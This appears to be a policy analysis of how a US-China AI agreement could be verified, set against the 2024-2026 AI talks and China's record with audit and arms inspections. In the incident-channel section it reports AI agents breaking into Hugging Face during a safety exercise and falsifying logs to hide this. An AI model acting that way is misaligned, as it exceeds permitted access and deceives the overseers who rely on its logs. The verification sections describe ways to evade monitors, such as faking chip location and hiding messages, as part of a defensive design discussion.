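A chip register would list every AI chip and its location. Koopmanschap and Barten would follow each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a data centre. They think this is practical because so few companies make the essential equipment and parts. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the most advanced lithography machines, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors. If every new chip went into the register, the stock of hidden chips could not grow, and it would matter less each year as old chips failed or fell behind newer ones.

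This works less well for China, which makes some of its own chips. Inspectors would have to count output at the plants that supply Huawei. If they also learned how many wafers went in, they could calculate the share of processors that work, a figure manufacturers keep secret.

An honest Chinese register would also have to list smuggled American chips, including any the army has obtained. American officials could use the register to find the smugglers and their customers, so Beijing would probably want a promise that they would not. Congress seems very unlikely to accept that. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is likely to be the hardest part of an agreement between the two countries.

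### Checking what the chips compute

Counting chips does not show what they are being used for. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, an inspector standing beside a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. Most of the technical proposals are designed to provide those tools without letting the inspector read the operator's data.

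Proposals for verifying AI work without exposing secrets usually rely on a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a system built on this idea. While the chips run, trusted equipment records hashes of the code and data and passes them to the other side. The inspectors later choose some of the hashes, and the operator sends the matching code and data to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard. Computers there check that the code and data produce the same hashes, test whether the work obeyed the rules, and send the inspectors only the result.

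Inspectors do not have to check everything. If a share p of the records is false and they pick k at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator who falsified one record in a thousand. This holds however much traffic the data centre handles.

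In hardware attestation, a device, which may be the AI chip itself, produces a record of its own activity that its owner cannot easily forge. Recent Nvidia chips offer confidential computing, which shields a calculation even from the machine's owner and can confirm what code ran. The Oxford group says this already works on a limited scale for data that is not very sensitive. Chips can also help confirm where they are. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2024 verification report describes measuring how long a chip takes to answer messages from several servers. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal must go both ways, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away.

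MIRI warns that a well-equipped state might extract the secret key from a chip and use it to fake the chip's location. Replacing today's chips with more secure ones would take years and would probably need help from both Nvidia and Huawei. Each government would also have to trust the other's chips, but Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip for hidden functions without destroying it.

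Equipment beside the chips may therefore be more practical. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for all the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It hashes whatever passes through and removes ways for an operator to hide a message, such as in spare fields in the data packets or in the exact time they are sent. A passive optical splitter lets the operator see everything that goes to the inspectors and confirm that they get only hashes. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

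The gateway is meant to stop the operator from secretly getting the results of a training run out of the building, though it would not stop the run itself. It works only if inspectors can make sure nobody has added another cable. Its designers estimate that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months, but so far it is only a design. Even the hashes may leak information, because their number and timing show how busy the data centre is.

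Baker and colleagues also suggest measuring how much electricity the chips use and comparing it with what the declared work should need. Power meters are mature technology and work without access to anyone's code, but the comparison is hard to make precise. If it could account for a million declared chips only to within 10 per cent, it would leave the work of 100,000 chips unexplained, enough for three runs at the 10²⁶ threshold. A cheater would have to spread the secret work thinly over many sites, which is possible but awkward.

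Each of these devices would require Beijing to let foreigners examine the wiring of its most important data centres and then let the device stay there. American companies would have to allow the same.

### Inspectors, whistleblowers and interviews

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that shield unrelated secrets. Inspectors might count the chips in one hall and check the seals on the monitoring equipment without entering the next hall. This can establish how many chips a declared site has and whether anyone has tampered with the equipment. Governments know how to run such inspections, having made hundreds of them in the first few years of START I, the American-Soviet nuclear treaty of 1991.

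Routine visits to declared sites are easier than looking for hidden ones, which requires inspectors to have the right to request access to undeclared sites at short notice. These challenge inspections are the most useful kind for detecting cheating, but also for spying, because a suspicious building may turn out to be a secret laboratory that has nothing to do with AI. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment now, so that later inspections would reveal less. China and the United States could both do this without waiting for a treaty.

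Hiding a large data centre takes many people, and any of them might talk. Whistleblower programmes could therefore help with every part of the agreement, including undeclared sites, and they need no new technology. How well they work depends on how likely staff are to report, and a government running a secret project would choose people unlikely to do so. If 100 people know about a secret run and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance, it falls to under 10 per cent.

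In China, reporting to foreigners is also dangerous. Under current law, an engineer who told an international inspector about a hidden cluster would risk a prison sentence at least as long as the editor Dong Yuyu's. Beijing would have to create a legal exemption and convince its citizens that it would honor it. Even then, most would probably want to know that they could leave the country with their families.

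Interviews with staff can expose a lie when two accounts of the same project conflict. They are quick to arrange and cost little, but it is hard to control what they reveal. An engineer who explains why a cluster was busy in March may mention the customer, the design of the model or the fault that delayed it. A government would want an official in the room, which would discourage staff from saying anything useful. China reportedly limits foreign travel by its AI researchers, which suggests that it already worries about much less formal conversations.

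Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification: features built into chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each would be largely independent of the others, so a cheater would have to defeat them all. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*, a 2024 survey by Wasil and colleagues, also combines old and new methods, such as inspections of chip factories, financial intelligence and whistleblowing. This is sensible because the methods fail for different reasons. For example, a loyal workforce may produce no whistleblowers, but its loyalty doesn't help anyone forge a hash. However, the three technical layers all work best on known chips, so the search for hidden ones would depend mainly on spies and informants.

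### How soon it could work

In a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin initiative, Harack and colleagues give the clearest timetable for verification. They judge whether states could verify different kinds of AI agreement today and after five years of serious effort.

| Example of an agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
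| Share knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Daley's agreement belongs in the fourth row. The five years would start only when governments committed to the work, and the estimate comes from researchers who want governments to make that commitment. But the researchers made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. They think equipment outside the chips might take as little as several months to design, build and install. New features inside the chips would take several years to spread through the world's stock of chips.

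Later work has made the plan more detailed, though the main doubts remain. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect cheaters could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until much more research is done. Koopmanschap and Barten are confident about controlling known chips but pessimistic about finding small hidden sites.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher 2024), the MIRI report, sounds more hopeful about the near term. It argues that physical access can often make up for immature technology if governments are willing to grant it. Access would help more with some agreements than others. Inspectors could confirm fairly soon that a data centre's chips are switched off, because they wouldn't need to know what the chips compute. Confirming that running chips are doing only permitted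 work is much harder. A complete halt would therefore be easier to verify than Daley's much milder agreement, though far harder to negotiate.

The two countries could do some of the research together before agreeing on any limits. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) finds that work on verification may suit rivals better than some other AI safety research, which can improve a rival's models or touch on weapons secrets. However, a partner could plant a back door in equipment they build together. In a Cold War precedent, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the nuclear test ban's verification system. Daley says AI is moving too fast for that schedule and suggests short rounds of testing that both sides can revise.

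### Why military use is harder to check

A rule on training AI may work because a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips in one or more buildings for weeks or months. Inspectors would have nothing comparable to check under a rule on how armies use AI. Once a developer has trained a model, a military unit can run it on far fewer machines, and many Chinese models are free to download. A drone carries its own processor, moves around and may operate where no inspector could safely go.

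Suppose the two countries agreed that a human must approve every strike by an armed drone. An inspector could examine a drone in its hangar and find software that waits for approval, but a technician could replace that software the same evening. To confirm compliance, the inspector would need to know which version was running in combat, how it chose targets, and how the operators communicated with it. That information would be very useful to an enemy, so neither army is likely to allow the inspection.

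Harack and colleagues expect that even five years of serious work would allow only limited verification here. One idea they want to explore is monitoring data centres built into containers, which an army could move to undisclosed places. That might work for computers that support a headquarters, but would not help with the processor inside a missile.

Governments could instead agree on what their forces must not do and judge each other by the results. They would then learn of a violation only after the damage was done. Often the results would not show whether a violation had occurred, because a strike that a person approved looks the same from outside as one that nobody approved. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither government can watch the other make that decision.

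## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

The United States and China have held official talks on AI since 2024, but nothing they have agreed lets either government inspect the other's chips, models or weapons. They have promised to share only news of serious accidents, and they have not said publicly which accidents this covers.

| When and where | What they agreed | Written text | What each side must reveal | Could the other side check? |
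|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | Nothing beyond the meeting itself | Separate accounts | Nothing | Nothing to check |
| November 2024, Peru | Humans keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | A sentence in the published accounts | Nothing | No |
| May 2026, Beijing | To hold a dialogue on AI | A Chinese spokesman's statement, days later | Nothing | Nothing to check |
| September 2026, Washington | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Two texts with different wording | Some incidents, not yet defined | Only if the victim notices |
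| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans stay involved in military decisions | None | Nothing | No |

### Geneva and Peru

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco. The talks produced no joint statement, cooperation project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Xu and Yang's *Talks open window for cooperation* (2024), in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that both sides called the meeting "constructive". Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

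Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a gloomier account. The Americans had come to talk about AI systems escaping human control, but the Chinese delegation treated this as an academic worry and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Sullivan was describing the other side's motives, but Chinese officials did have grounds for suspicion, since Washington had banned sales of Nvidia's A100 chip to China 19 months earlier.

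In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents met in Peru and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is much narrower than an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes it. Command and control also includes the radars that warn of an attack and the networks that carry orders, so an army could use AI to sort radar signals and still keep the promise made in Peru. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines instead.

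Neither side gave up much by making the promise, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. Sullivan valued it mainly as proof that the two governments could agree on something about AI.

### How the talks restarted

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue but found little interest. That changed in the spring of 2026, when the hacking skills of Anthropic's new Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, one contributor explains that American companies could build powerful hacking tools and deny them to China, while Chinese telecoms and logistics networks remained exposed. Beijing therefore had its own reason to want rules on misuse and crisis communication.

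Neither government's account of Trump's May meeting with Xi in Beijing explicitly mentioned technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The public learned of the agreement to hold a dialogue on AI from officials' remarks. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed it on 19 May in reply to a question, saying that the two countries should promote the development of AI and improve its governance. His description had little in common with that of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who, Semafor reported, told CNBC that the talks would be about "best practices" for keeping AI models away from non-state actors.

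### One agreement in two versions

After Xi's return visit to Washington in September, each government published its own text. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two texts agree on the main points, a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and says the next exchange will happen "by November 2026", while the State Council calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and says "in November 2026".

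Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has told his government to say "super intelligence" (SI). The White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), claims that both leaders agreed to use the new term. The Chinese passage on the dialogue uses "AI" throughout. For now the change is mostly branding, because American officials use the two terms interchangeably. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, which do not yet exist. If an ordinary chatbot company caused an accident, a government that wanted to stay silent could argue that no "SI incident" had occurred.

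The presidents also described their aims differently. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Trump saying before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said at the White House that AI development should always remain under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance and asked for the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump has rejected global regulation altogether.

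Bessent was more specific than either text. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could be useful, since Chinese developers publish little about their safety tests. It would still be voluntary, and a government could describe its methods without disclosing results.

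### What an incident channel needs

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's broadcaster, that each government needs a domestic system that makes its major AI companies report serious incidents. He said the two governments then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and that each probably needs technical staff assigned to the work.

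The reporting duty comes first because a government cannot pass on what it does not know. VOA, citing Reuters, describes an incident in which nearly 700 agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. The agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Falsified logs can delay a developer's discovery of an accident, so even a company with a strict duty to report might send its warning late.

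The experts VOA interviewed differ on the threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warning but produces more notices, each of which reveals to a rival something about what a company's models can do and which safeguards failed. Triolo says the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects such information.

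Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. Governments have some reason to report accidents, because a victim that mistakes one for an attack may retaliate, but they are very unlikely to report their own hacking. Sisson wants both leaders to hear quickly about any incident that affected nuclear command systems, so the channel would need a route past the technical staff.

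Those staff have to understand each other. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both countries need institutions that can define risk thresholds, evaluate what models can do, and speak with enough authority to sustain an agreement. It estimates that the process will take at least one to two years. Triolo suggests that existing AI safety institutions could fill this role.

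Each government could partly check whether the other was using the channel honestly. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network, the victim might find the intrusion, and Beijing could then ask why nobody had warned it. An accident contained within a laboratory would have no foreign victim, so the other government would learn of it only through spies, leaks or a voluntary report. But these accidents could give the earliest warning that a developer was losing control of a model.

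### The unwritten understanding at Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

Without a text, the rule is unclear. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent also said that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. A rule covering every military decision would bar a drone from choosing its own target, but one covering only major operations would let a general order an offensive and leave drones to pick the targets. "Involved" is also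 vague, since it could describe an officer who reviews every strike or one who only switches the system on.

Chinese accounts do not settle the question. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the official Xinhua report, in which Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. He had used almost the same words at the White House in September, before anyone had mentioned an understanding on military decisions, so his statement is weak evidence that he accepts Bessent's version. Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, but Beijing has not publicly committed to anything as specific.

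*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that by late November neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Both armed forces are also moving towards greater autonomy. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times article, reported that on 30 September the US Secretary of War announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Liao worries that under wartime pressure commanders will come to rely on the machine's recommendation, and an officer who approved every recommendation within seconds would still satisfy most readings of the Shenzhen understanding.

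### Chips in the same week

On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

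The timing must have looked like confirmation to Chinese officials who already regard American talk of limits as a trap. Triolo argues in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* that publicly treating Chinese AI as the product of theft and loopholes makes technical talks on safety harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations goes further and would consider loosening export controls in exchange for a safety pact. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) instead want to keep export controls and policy on open-source models out of the talks.

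Keeping chips off the agenda makes sense for talks about testing or accidents, where raising the subject would only revive the quarrel that spoiled the Geneva meeting. It would not work for an agreement to limit training runs, which depends on an honest count of each country's chips. Beijing has little reason to give one while Washington is trying to reduce the number of chips China has.

### How far each side is willing to go

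Chatham House, a London research institute, argues that enforceable agreements are not politically viable for either country at present. China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and sees no reason to restrain them by treaty when it could regulate them at home.

The weights of many Chinese models are already public, while those of the leading American models are not, so inspectors who demanded weights would threaten more American secrets than Chinese ones. Beijing has more to fear from disclosing training methods, military customers and the location of its chips. The inspection technologies being developed are also meant to work without revealing the weights, although none is ready. Chatham House is probably right about what China would accept today, but its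 argument does not rule out checks that reveal less.

American officials say openly that they do not want to slow down. "We must stay ahead," Bessent said in the interview announcing the Shenzhen understanding. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". He has also spoken of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" agreed with Xi, but he opposes anything that might "control or stifle" the technology. Neither man offered Beijing a look inside an American laboratory in these statements. In May, Aalok Mehta of the research centre CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that there was almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they see a winner-takes-all race. The newspaper also reported an American fear that Beijing will win concessions by pleading that it is behind, as some in Washington believe it did when it joined the World Trade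 Organization.

Chinese opinion is also divided. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and commentators were claiming Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. But the newsletter AI Safety in China reports that Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, in February urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks, and that a scholar at a leading state academy called in January for reviving the official dialogue. Neither of them makes policy, but their remarks suggest that officials in Beijing can support talks without appearing naive.

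Several American analysts want to use this opening to build confidence through small exchanges that make each side less likely to misread the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. VOA reports that he also told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that dialogue could still help both governments understand the risks. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiations, and want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts.

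This is a sensible way to begin because it requires little information that either side would have to hide. It has limits as a route to verification, since two governments can compare testing methods for years without learning how many chips the other has. The exchanges would help most if officials got to know their counterparts and could later negotiate with them over harder subjects.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reporting on the preparations has focused mainly on chips, rare earths and the trade truce, which comes up for renewal on 10 January. A new Congress also takes office that month, and Democrats have signalled that they will press for stricter chip controls. Before then, the two leaders could at least put the Shenzhen understanding and a threshold for the incident channel in writing, with matching English and Chinese texts, since neither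 step would require an inspector.

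## When China has let inspectors in, and when it has not

China has let foreign inspectors read the audit files of some of its best-known companies and visit a uranium enrichment plant and ordinary chemical plants. But it has refused to give the World Health Organization (WHO) detailed records of the first Covid patients, and has stopped reporting how much civilian plutonium it holds. The audit dispute has the fullest public record, and is the only one of these cases in which an American regulator carries out the inspections.

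### Ten years of refusal

A company that sells shares on an American exchange must publish accounts checked by an independent auditor. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to check the auditors. Its inspectors read the auditor's working papers, the file of evidence behind the audit opinion, and judge whether the evidence was good enough, without redoing the audit. Foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States must allow the same inspections. According to *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*, a fact sheet from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, more than 50 jurisdictions complied and only mainland China and Hong Kong did not.

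Beijing objected on national security grounds. Working papers can include contracts, customer lists and bank records, and those of a state-owned company may describe government projects. Chinese law barred companies from giving the board potentially sensitive information, as China Briefing's *US Audit Breakthrough May Prevent Chinese Company Delistings* explains. *US and Chinese regulators sign landmark agreement* (Sassi, Hung and Leung, 2022) traces the decade-long impasse to 2012, when American regulators brought proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of the five largest accounting firms.

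In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, admitted it had invented about $300 million of sales. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. Under the act, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board decides each year whether a foreign authority is preventing it from fully inspecting auditors. After three such findings in a row, the SEC must ban trading in the shares of companies that use those auditors. The board made its first finding against mainland China and Hong Kong in 2021. South China Morning Post's *US accounting regulator finds ‘unacceptable rate’ of shortcomings in mainland China audits* reports that nearly 170 mainland companies, together worth $1.5 trillion, faced delisting.

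Beijing began to give way a few months later. The board opened three investigations in March 2022, and in April the China Securities Regulatory Commission started passing on the documents the board had asked for. Chinese regulators also revised their confidentiality rules for audit papers, according to Yicai Global. On 12 August five state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. South China Morning Post's *China Life Insurance, PetroChina and Sinopec to delist from NYSE* reports that they blamed low trading volumes, high costs and regulatory issues. Two weeks later the two sides signed an inspection agreement.

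Beijing may have been moving its most sensitive companies out of reach before it let the inspectors in. Nobody has confirmed this, and it would have only partly worked, because the inspectors still chose to review audits of large state-owned companies that autumn.

The two governments described the agreement differently, according to a comparison by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The American government said its inspectors have direct access to everyone who worked on an audit. The Chinese government said the Americans receive the papers through Chinese regulators, who also take part in the interviews. Both accounts can be true, since a Chinese official can hand over a complete file and sit silently through an interview, but a witness may say less with that official in the room.

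The Chinese regulator also said that the terms bind both sides equally and that each may inspect audit firms in the other's territory, according to China Justice Observer. This wording let Beijing present a concession as cooperation between equals. In practice, the inspections matter mainly to the Americans, because Chinese companies list in New York far more often than American companies list in Shanghai.

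### What the inspectors did and found

The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) describes the first inspections step by step. The board would call its access complete only if it could choose firms and audits without consulting Chinese officials, see whole working papers and keep copies as needed, and question anyone involved.

It picked two firms, KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PwC in Hong Kong, and told nobody in China until after the agreement was signed. Staff then listed the kinds of audit that Beijing had previously refused to open, including those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries, and chose from that list. They started with five audits and later added one at each firm in which the firm had done only part of the work for another auditor. They added an eighth after one firm disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork. The freedom to add audits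 during the visit was valuable because an auditor can tidy up files that it knows inspectors will ask for.

More than 30 of the board's staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks and read thousands of pages. To test the promise about copies, they asked for one batch of documents halfway through and another at the end, and Chinese officials met both deadlines. The board had sent its list of witnesses on 22 August, four days before the signing. It finished taking testimony on 11 November, as planned, and on 15 December it withdrew its findings against China and Hong Kong.

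The board was judging its own success when it reported full access, and both governments wanted it to reach that conclusion, but its inspection results make the claim more believable. The PCAOB reported in 2023 that in all four audits at KPMG Huazhen, and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its work on the company's accounts or financial controls. Chinese officials probably would not have left problems in seven of the eight files if they had been removing signs of poor work. The eight audits were chosen partly for their risk, so they cannot give a failure rate for the whole country, and the board said that first inspections elsewhere had produced similar results.

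In November 2023, the board fined three firms and four auditors a total of $7.9 million. Until then, its highest fine on a firm based in China had been $50,000, according to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2023). PwC Hong Kong paid $4 million and PwC China $3 million because staff had shared answers to compulsory training tests. Williams says in *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB’s Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms* that more than 1,000 people took part in Hong Kong and hundreds on the mainland. The third firm, Shandong Haoxin, and four of its auditors paid $940,000, partly for falsifying an audit report.

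Cheating on a training test has little to do with the secrets that Beijing said it was protecting. The smaller Haoxin case is better evidence of access, because the board needed Chinese documents and witnesses to prove it. Free Malaysia Today's *US audit inspectors announce US$7.9mil fines against China-based firms* (2023) quotes Erica Williams, who then chaired the board, as saying that Chinese authorities "have not interfered with our ability to investigate completely".

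In July 2025 the board also penalized one of the auditors in the Luckin affair, the Hong Kong firm Centurion ZD. It permanently barred the firm and fined it and its only partner $75,000 over audit work for Luckin and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

### Whether the access still holds

The inspections soon spread to more companies. Taipei Times reported that the second round, in June 2023, covered about a dozen companies, including the ride-hailing company Didi. The two audit firms inspected in 2022 audited 40 per cent, by market value, of the US-listed companies with auditors in China or Hong Kong. By the end of 2023, the board had inspected firms that audited 99 per cent of that market value. In *Financial Statement Auditors*, a September 2025 speech, PCAOB's acting chair George Botic said the inspections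 were in their fourth year and had produced critical findings at every firm. PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* listed no determination in effect against any country in December 2025.

Inspectors still had access in October 2026. The board's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days on the mainland that month, the first visit there by a head of the board since the agreement. He watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai and met China's chief securities regulator and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). The first inspections took place in Hong Kong, but his staff now do at least some of this work on the mainland. According to a brief Chinese statement carried by Yicai, the two sides discussed continuing their cooperation.

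Most of the visible doubts about the agreement now come from the American side. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) notes that Logothetis went while Washington was stepping up its scrutiny of the agreement. Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026) reports that in February Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, had told senators that the board would examine whether it had "robust access". A month earlier the SEC (2026) had cut the board's budget by 9.4 per cent, to $362.1 million.

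Logothetis also wants inspectors everywhere to use audit firms' own assessments of which clients are risky. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) says this could let the board inspect more audits. In China, however, it would give the inspected firms some influence over which audits inspectors choose, which fits badly with the first of the board's three conditions.

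Botic said that about 70 companies based in mainland China had listed in the United States in 2025 by the time he spoke, and that most used auditors outside China. The board can inspect an auditor in New York without Beijing's permission, but that auditor may find it hard to check a warehouse in Henan. Botic promised to look closely at these audits.

Congress also strengthened the threat of delisting in December 2022 by cutting the number of findings that trigger a trading ban from three to two. Beijing would therefore have less time to change its mind if it obstructed the inspectors again.

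### Nuclear sites and plutonium

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers, including China, to accept inspections. China volunteered for them under an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, which took effect in 1989. Beijing lists civilian facilities it is willing to open, and the agency chooses a few of them to inspect. One is a plant in Shaanxi that enriches uranium in centrifuges supplied by Russia. In 2002 China became the first of the five to bring into force an additional protocol with the agency, though its version mainly covers nuclear dealings with countries without nuclear weapons.

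These inspections have lasted because they pose little risk to Beijing. Each year, the agency usually concludes that material at the selected sites in China and the other nuclear powers stayed in peaceful use, or that the government withdrew it as the agreement allows. It draws no such conclusion about sites it did not inspect, so a government hiding a weapons plant could sign the same agreement. The arrangement does give Beijing a good reputation and reassure foreign suppliers.

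Plutonium is more sensitive. In 1997 China and eight other countries agreed to publish their stocks of civilian plutonium every year through the IAEA. In its last report, China declared 40.9 kilograms at the end of 2016. The agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so the declared stock was enough for about five.

China was also building a plant in Gansu to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, with a planned capacity of 200 tonnes of fuel a year. Used fuel from ordinary power reactors is about 1 per cent plutonium, so at full capacity the plant would produce about two tonnes of plutonium a year, enough for 250 bombs. China has also built fast reactors in Fujian that could produce plutonium well suited to weapons. Beijing says the programme is civilian, and nobody has shown publicly that China has used this material in bombs.

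China had still not resumed its reports by 2025 and has not explained in any detail why it stopped. The timing suggests that it wanted to avoid revealing how fast it could build warheads. The yearly figure was of almost no use to a rival while the stock was tiny, but a report that showed the stock growing by tonnes would have helped American planners make that estimate. China also had little to lose by stopping, because the reports were voluntary and no country had set a penalty for missing one.

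### Chemical plants

Chemical inspections have gone much better. China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when it took effect in 1997. The treaty bans chemical weapons and opens civilian industry to inspection, because many ingredients of nerve agents and mustard gas also have ordinary uses. Governments declare their plants, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit some of them. For many ordinary plants, they give five days' notice and stay for up to 24 hours. They have carried out several hundred inspections in China.

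Beijing has good reasons to accept inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States and every other member face the same rules. If China were outside the treaty, members could not trade certain chemicals with it, which would hurt its large chemical industry. The treaty also lets plants protect trade secrets through managed access. China benefits directly from one set of inspections, because the Japanese army left large numbers of chemical shells on its territory in 1945. Japan has to pay for destroying them, and OPCW inspectors check the work.

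The inspections prove less about hidden weapons, because inspectors routinely visit only declared sites. Any member can demand a challenge inspection elsewhere, but none has ever done so. The US State Department has said in recent years that it cannot certify China's compliance, citing research on drugs and toxins that might have military uses. The United States could ask for an inspection of the laboratories doing this research, but it may hesitate because it would have to reveal what it knows, might find nothing, and could face a Chinese demand in return.

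### The nuclear talks that stopped

American and Chinese officials held arms control consultations in Washington in November 2023, their first in nearly five years. The Americans wanted smaller steps to reduce the risk of a nuclear accident or misunderstanding, and the two sides did not discuss letting inspectors count warheads. On 17 July 2024 China's foreign ministry announced that it had suspended further rounds, and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

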